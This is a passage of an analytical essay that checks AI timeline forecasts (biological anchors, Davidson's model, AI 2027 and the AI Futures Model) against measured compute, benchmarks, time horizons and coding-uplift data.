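The first two errors largely cancelled. Cotra's inputs imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ operations, close to outside estimates of roughly 5 × 10²⁶. OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, would have given about 6 × 10²⁸ if extended from GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra's economic reasoning about what developers would pay therefore predicted compute much better than the best-known trend line did, although the near-exact match was partly luck.

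Cotra's serious error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source found that the computation needed to match an early image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can optimise for a narrow test more easily than for general ability. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that she should have assumed progress faster than her source had found, because later research showed faster gains on difficult tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

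Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the threefold yearly improvement to better training data as well as better techniques. The difference from Cotra's assumption is still too large to be explained by definitions alone. Under the medium-horizon anchor, she capped total improvement by 2100 at a thousandfold. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, developers passed that cap in 2026.

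The simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor changes one input at a time from 2020 onwards to show how much each one matters. It ignores the limits on spending and algorithms.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 2044 |
| Ten times as many operations per dollar | 2.5-fold | 2041 |
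| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months | 3.1-fold | 2039 |
| Algorithmic efficiency triples every year | 5.6-fold | 2032 |

Extending the 16-month trend unchanged would have been more accurate than adjusting it, though still too slow. The table also shows that the choice of anchor matters less than it seems to. A tenfold error in the required compute moves the date by about two and a half years at the original growth rate, and by only about one year at the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Alexander reports.

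### Errors in inputs and errors in structure

Several forecasters have run the same two models with different inputs, which helps separate bad inputs from bad structure.

| Model | Inputs | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Superforecasters' forecasts, 2022 | About 2090 |
| Biological anchors | Cotra's, 2020 | About 2050 |
| Davidson's | His own, 2023 | 2043 |
| Davidson's | Same, but a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations | 2034 |
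| Davidson's | Crox's, 2025 | Late 2028 |

Cotra's model forecasts transformative AI forty years later with superforecasters' median inputs than with Cotra's own, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and the price of computing to fall more slowly. Hadshar reports that even with these inputs, the model gives a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters' own median forecast was under 4 percent.

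Using correct growth rates matters about as much as including feedback loops. Davidson attributes roughly six years of the difference between his dates and Cotra's to early AI systems speeding up progress. Crox started from the best-guess run of the online version of Davidson's model, which gave 2040. Updating only the growth of computing power and algorithms moved the date to late 2034, also about six years earlier.

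The rest of Crox's revision is a matter of judgement. Crox assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already do 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and used this to lower the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². With both changes, the model gives late 2028, and Crox's summary estimate across several scenarios is 2030. Crox admits that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to test, so the new date depends on an uncertain assumption as well as on better data.

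The retrospectives both find that the original inputs were far too low, but they also differ on the size of the error. Crox puts actual growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's online model, while Astral Codex Ten compares 10.7-fold with 3.6-fold.

Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's model was sound and that one badly estimated input ruined the forecast. This is convincing for the projection of affordable compute but premature for the anchors themselves, since no one has yet trained an AI that everybody accepts as transformative and measured the compute it took. The model gives 2030, 2050 or 2090 depending on who chooses the inputs, so it provides little information beyond them. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) also reran the model and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. Hobbhahn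 objected that entering the rates of progress as single numbers instead of ranges made Cotra's forecast too confident.

Cotra's model also had structural errors. It treated progress in algorithms as independent of investment in research. In the 2022 update, she called her three projections "simple trendline forecasts" and wanted to replace them with a model of how research spending produces progress. She also now thought that AI would not need to automate all of science to be transformative, because automating AI research would soon lead to automating the rest. She moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040.

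Davidson's model includes that research loop but leaves out data as a separate input and assumes that companies start using new AI immediately. A shortage of training data or slow adoption would push his forecast dates later, so correcting the model's structure would not necessarily make them earlier.

### Near-term outputs of the feedback models

In Davidson's report, the median doubling time for software efficiency is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.2 years in the final year. Software that triples in efficiency every year doubles in about 0.6 years, a pace the simulation reaches less than two years before full automation. This is probably because the simulation started too slowly, not because full automation is that close. Davidson cautiously assumed an initial doubling time of 2.5 years, although the same report says elsewhere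 that software efficiency was already doubling roughly every year.

Crox's rerun forecast that by the end of 2025, leading AI companies' revenue would grow three- to tenfold and Anthropic would probably reach its AI Safety Level 3, which calls for stricter safeguards. Annualised revenue rose more than threefold at OpenAI and about ninefold at Anthropic, which applied the Level 3 safeguards to a model in May 2025. But these successes are only weak evidence for the feedback loops, because Crox calculated the growth of computing power for these scenarios in a separate spreadsheet that left out AI's early help with research, and then used judgement to estimate what such systems would be able to do.

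METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. The loop may therefore have started earlier than in Crox's central scenario, where AI progress barely speeds up in 2026 and 2027. But the estimate covers only one company, and it can't establish whether λ is larger than β. Automating some tasks gives research a one-time boost, so progress could speed up temporarily even if the loop eventually slows.

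Davidson's 2023 report also noted that a model can often do better by working longer on a problem, a source of progress that a trend in training compute would have missed. It cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Including this trade-off made the best-guess date about five years earlier. Reasoning models rely on the same principle. The report did not predict when companies would start selling such models, but it identified this cause of faster progress before the effect appeared in benchmark scores.

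Cotra's recent short-term forecasts, which are based on her own judgement rather than biological anchors, have been both too high and too low. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI revenue. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that by March 2026 she already considered her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

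### Bounds, distributions and sandboxes

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the use of Cotra's model in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, and that researchers may find a cheaper one first. If so, an arrival in the early 2030s would not refute the model. But Cotra also published probabilities, including an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, and its arrival by then would count against them. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of an early date because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation. So far, the errors in its inputs suggest that it understated that chance.

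Davidson adjusted the simulation's results by eye to account for delays and sudden breakthroughs. This widened the 10th-to-90th percentile range for the time between 20 and 100 percent automation from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years. He described his probabilities as "massively in flux". He also noted that the model can project what share of tasks AI could do, but not when AI will become superhuman at deception.

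GATE is the hardest of the three to score. Epoch AI offers it as a sandbox in which users vary the parameters and compare policies, so it can project very different futures. It becomes a forecast only when someone commits to one set of parameters in advance.

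## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model against events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of research feedback in AI. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The forecasts in its appendices combine METR's time-horizon trend with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so they offer a chance to see what the loop added. They came from simulations with feedback, but not from the system dynamics school.

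### How the 2025 forecasts worked

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". Using 5 percent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Their simpler method extends the time horizon:

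1. Start at 15 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80 percent success.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time. Lifland chose ten years, mainly because benchmark tasks are easier than real work.
3. Assume that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months at first, a compromise between METR's long-run rate and the faster rate of 2024.
4. Allow the doubling time to change. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that it stays constant, 45 percent that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and 10 percent that doublings slow down.
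5. Add about four months to make the system cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they release.
6. Shorten the result to reflect AI's growing help with research.

Lifland put more weight on the "benchmarks and gaps" method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on the research benchmark RE-Bench, then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median estimates were 18 months to handle longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for work without ready-made tests, 1.4 for several interacting projects, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything forgotten.

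The first method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. The second gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Three professional forecasters at FutureSearch used the same model with their own estimates and got 2032. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains their later forecast and warns that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people usually discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A defender of the forecast replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but accepted the critic's warning.

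*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) then assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, as in the story. It estimated how long humans alone would need to reach each later milestone, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software research | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5-fold | 4 |
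| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25-fold | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250-fold | 95 |
| Superintelligence in every field | April 2028 | 2,000-fold | – |

If the speed-up grows steadily from 25-fold to 250-fold, 19 years of human research takes under four months. There was very little evidence for the later estimates. The 80 percent range for the 95-year estimate ran from 2.4 years to a million years.

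### A curve that reaches infinity

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes T₀ and each later one takes 10 percent less time, then n doublings take

time = T₀ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times T₀ in total. With T₀ at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

| Horizon required, in working time | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10 percent shorter |
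|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 | 41 |

Lifland's requirement is more than eighty times Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve it adds only eight months. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), centres on this point. The curve would still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if it started at a nanosecond and the requirement were a trillion years.

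METR's data could not justify this particular curve either. With only 11 data points, titotal fitted it and another accelerating curve about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust. These are five of them:

| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
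|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| The growth rate of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster. And although the write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

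Lifland and Kokotajlo's reply was posted with the critique. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve, and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical output. They accepted that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible. They defended using judgement where there was no data, and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 "a serious possibility".

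That last claim was reasonable, since even the unaccelerated trend of 2024–25 reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2027. But titotal was right that the simulation added little evidence for it. The forecasters had chosen a curve that makes an early date almost certain, and they believed in that curve mainly because of an intuition that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but argues that such models are still useful. Its author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code.

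### The time-horizon forecast in September 2026

The original code also had a bug. Let m₀ be the current speed of algorithmic progress relative to progress without AI, m₁ the speed once a superhuman coder exists, and s the fraction of the way there. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to use the first of these formulas but coded the second:

intended: m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) · ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^s

coded: m = m₀ · (m₁/m₀)^s

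With m₀ at 1.1 and m₁ at 8.5, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic reported in December 2025 that this error had moved their median date by about nine months.

The next table shows what Lifland's median settings imply for September 2026. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent success, because METR's later figures use that success rate. The coded version of this calculation puts the arrival of the superhuman coder within about two months of the dates the group later published for its two main curves, January 2027 and September 2028.

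| Growth of the time horizon | No research speed-up | Speed-up as intended | Speed-up as coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | 16 hours | 21 hours | 32 hours |
| Each doubling 10 percent shorter | 30 hours | 70 hours | About 900 hours |

METR measured GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. Extrapolating METR's 2024 trend with no feedback gave 39 hours, the most accurate forecast, while its long-run trend gave 6. Most of the cells in the table are much closer to the measurement than the long-run trend is, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic gave weight to the faster growth of 2024. But the story depended on the bottom-right cell, which was too high by a factor of more than 20, a larger miss than the long-run trend's, which was too low by a factor of about 7.

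### The AI Futures Model

In May 2025 Lifland added diminishing returns to research and made smaller changes, which moved the first method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. In December the group replaced both methods with a single simulation, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It has three stages:

- **Coding.** AI gradually takes over programming until it becomes an "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff. This is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder.
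- **Research taste.** AI becomes better at choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher.
- **Self-improvement.** AI does all the research, and progress either accelerates or runs into a shortage of computing power for experiments.

The new model's median trajectory reached a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model's accelerating curve. Most of the shift came from changes to the model rather than new data about AI. Two of the five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The group had previously assumed that doubling research productivity would double the rate of software progress indefinitely. Another year came from treating computing power for experiments as a separate input, one from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one from revised parameters.

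The forecast for the stage after full automation changed even more. In the 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the feedback loop sped up on its own. In the median case of the same group's new model, with improvements in research taste alone, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, and doublings get faster in only 38 percent of simulations. Research in the new model therefore usually needs more computing power to keep accelerating.

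The forecast date for full coding automation still depended on the shape of the time-horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave 2029 if the curve accelerated and 2034 if the doubling time was constant, or 2030 if it stayed at the recent four months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the one parameter, out of the model's 33, that governs this shape could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. The time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on easily checked software tasks, but only hours or days at 90 percent reliability.

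The AI Futures Project accepted much of this objection in its August 2026 update. The preferred version of the model now extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus one doubles every D months, the wait for an automated coder is

wait = D · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is uplift today and U is the uplift of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D, which gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months.

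| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Date if uplift minus one doubles every 5 months | Date if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04-fold | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2-fold | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2-fold | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4-fold | September 2027 | May 2027 |

These dates span three years instead of twenty-one, so changing the anchor made the model less sensitive. In the full simulation, growth speeds up along the way. A reader of the update quoted the simulation's median for Kokotajlo's settings as October 2027, with an 80 percent range from November 2026 to May 2031.

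The updated model can also set the date from company revenue or from the time horizon. Kokotajlo took some confidence from all three methods giving similar dates. But the five energy models of 1979 also agreed with one another, and the same few people chose the inputs for all three of these methods. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The group's forecast dates have also shifted with recent news. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 in December 2025 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. This is proper updating, but the revisions also resemble the projections of the energy forecasters, which Sterman could imitate by extrapolating recent growth.

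### Grading the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the pace its scenario predicted. An outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had judged reality to be only about a month behind the scenario. By then, six months after the scenario's publication, a pace of 65 percent would have meant a delay of two months.

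The August 2026 update raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, since the group dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and estimated public and internal research speed-up separately. The group judged the story's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort and the leading American companies were less secure than the story described. The biggest quantitative error was in how much the public cared about AI. The group still thought the best Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted, at seven months instead of six.

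None of these gradings includes a baseline, so a pace of 65 percent doesn't show whether a simpler forecast would have done better. If a measure moved 65 percent as far as the story predicted, any trend line that predicted between 30 and 100 percent of the story's progress would have been closer. The next table compares the story's main testable numbers with simple forecasts available in April 2025.

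| Quantity | AI 2027 | Plain trend | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85 percent | 79 percent | About 75 percent | Trend |
| Time horizon, September 2026 | About 900 hours | 6 or 39 hours | About 40 hours | Trend |
| AI's effect on the speed of algorithmic progress, late 2026 | 2-fold | No change | Perhaps 2-fold at Anthropic | AI 2027 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 2031 to 2035 | None reported yet | Not yet known |

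The trend for SWE-bench Verified is a straight line through the record scores of October 2024 (49 percent) and February 2025 (62 percent). The dates for the superhuman coder are titotal's, calculated from METR's long-run trend. There was no series to extrapolate in 2025 for the effect on research, so the trend forecaster has to assume that the rate of progress stays the same.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

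The two methods differ mainly in that assumption. If AI does a growing share of the research, progress should accelerate even when spending grows at a steady rate, whereas under a fixed trend it should not.

Direct measurements of coding uplift disagree widely. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25-fold with a model released in September 2025 to 4-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. On those figures, the gain above 1-fold grew twelvefold in seven months. But the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from the change in method. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04- to 1.2-fold, although METR thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project cites Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7-fold for all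 AI research labour.

Coding uplift overstates the effect on research, which also needs experiments, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled in speed is more relevant. We can check whether the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a change of that size. Suppose the pace of progress rose evenly from 14 points a year in October 2025 to 28 points a year in October 2026, then stayed there. The record score should then exceed the old 14-point-a-year trend by 7 · (k/12)² points k months after October 2025, for k up to 12.

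| Record-setting model | Months after October 2025 | Expected points above the line | Actual points above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 13 | 8.2 | 6 |

The scores are roughly consistent with a doubling, though somewhat low. But until November they were just as consistent with no acceleration, so nearly all the evidence for acceleration comes from one model.

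The time horizon gives even less support. It doubled about every 133 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and about every 95 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but this apparent acceleration is sensitive to GPT-5's measured horizon of 2.3 hours. If the true horizon was 3 hours, it doubled about every 103 days in both periods. METR also changed its tasks in between. Over the whole period the horizon grew at the rate it had already reached in 2024, when few people thought AI was doing much of the research.

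### Spending, chips, training methods and chance

More spending could also explain faster progress, but not easily for the industry as a whole. Sales of AI computing power have grown at a steady rate since 2024. That rate already includes the better performance of newer chips, so neither larger purchases nor better hardware has made total supply accelerate. Spending could more easily explain faster progress at a single company. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. Such growth could pay for a growing share of the world's chips. Newer hardware may also suddenly make a larger model practical, which would produce a jump in scores.

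Changes in training methods are a stronger alternative explanation. In December 2025 Kokotajlo attributed the faster benchmark progress since 2024 mainly to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate once reinforcement learning used most of the available compute. Growth has not yet slowed, which is evidence against his timing but not necessarily against the cause he proposed. Brendan Halstead, his co-author on the model, mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that could produce above-trend progress in 2026. This apparently means that companies postponed larger initial training runs and then got the gains in a short time.

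Chance is also a possible explanation. About one score in twenty should land above the top of a 90 percent range, and Claude Fable 5.2's score was right at that edge.

The cleanest test of research feedback would compare new models with older ones trained on the same amount of compute, since feedback should make algorithms improve faster. Outsiders cannot run this test while companies keep their training compute secret, but another year of scores will help. The old trend line reaches 182 in November 2027, and the record should be near that value if Claude Fable 5.2's score was luck. A one-time gain followed by the old growth rate would give about 188, and a lasting doubling of the pace would give about 202. A score of 202 would rule out a lucky result or a single jump, but it would not distinguish research feedback from much higher spending.

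### What the group predicted in advance

*AI 2027* gave a size and a date for the speed-up. In its scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as they would without AI, twice as fast by the end of the year and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 fits this schedule well, and a fixed trend could not have produced such a schedule.

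However, the two figures measure different things. AI 2027 compares algorithmic progress with and without AI, while METR compares Anthropic's overall progress with the company's earlier pace, so METR's figure can include the effects of spending and new training methods. AI 2027 also set its starting level of uplift too high, and the group later said its estimate for early 2025 was about right for late 2025.

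By then the group had also reduced the effect of AI on research in its model. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark progress would slow down within a year or two, and considered the start of a runaway acceleration "plausible (though not likely)". He therefore expected slower progress when the group had a more careful model, just before progress appears to have sped up. AI 2027 had the better date, but derived it partly from a speed-up formula that its authors later found to be wrong.
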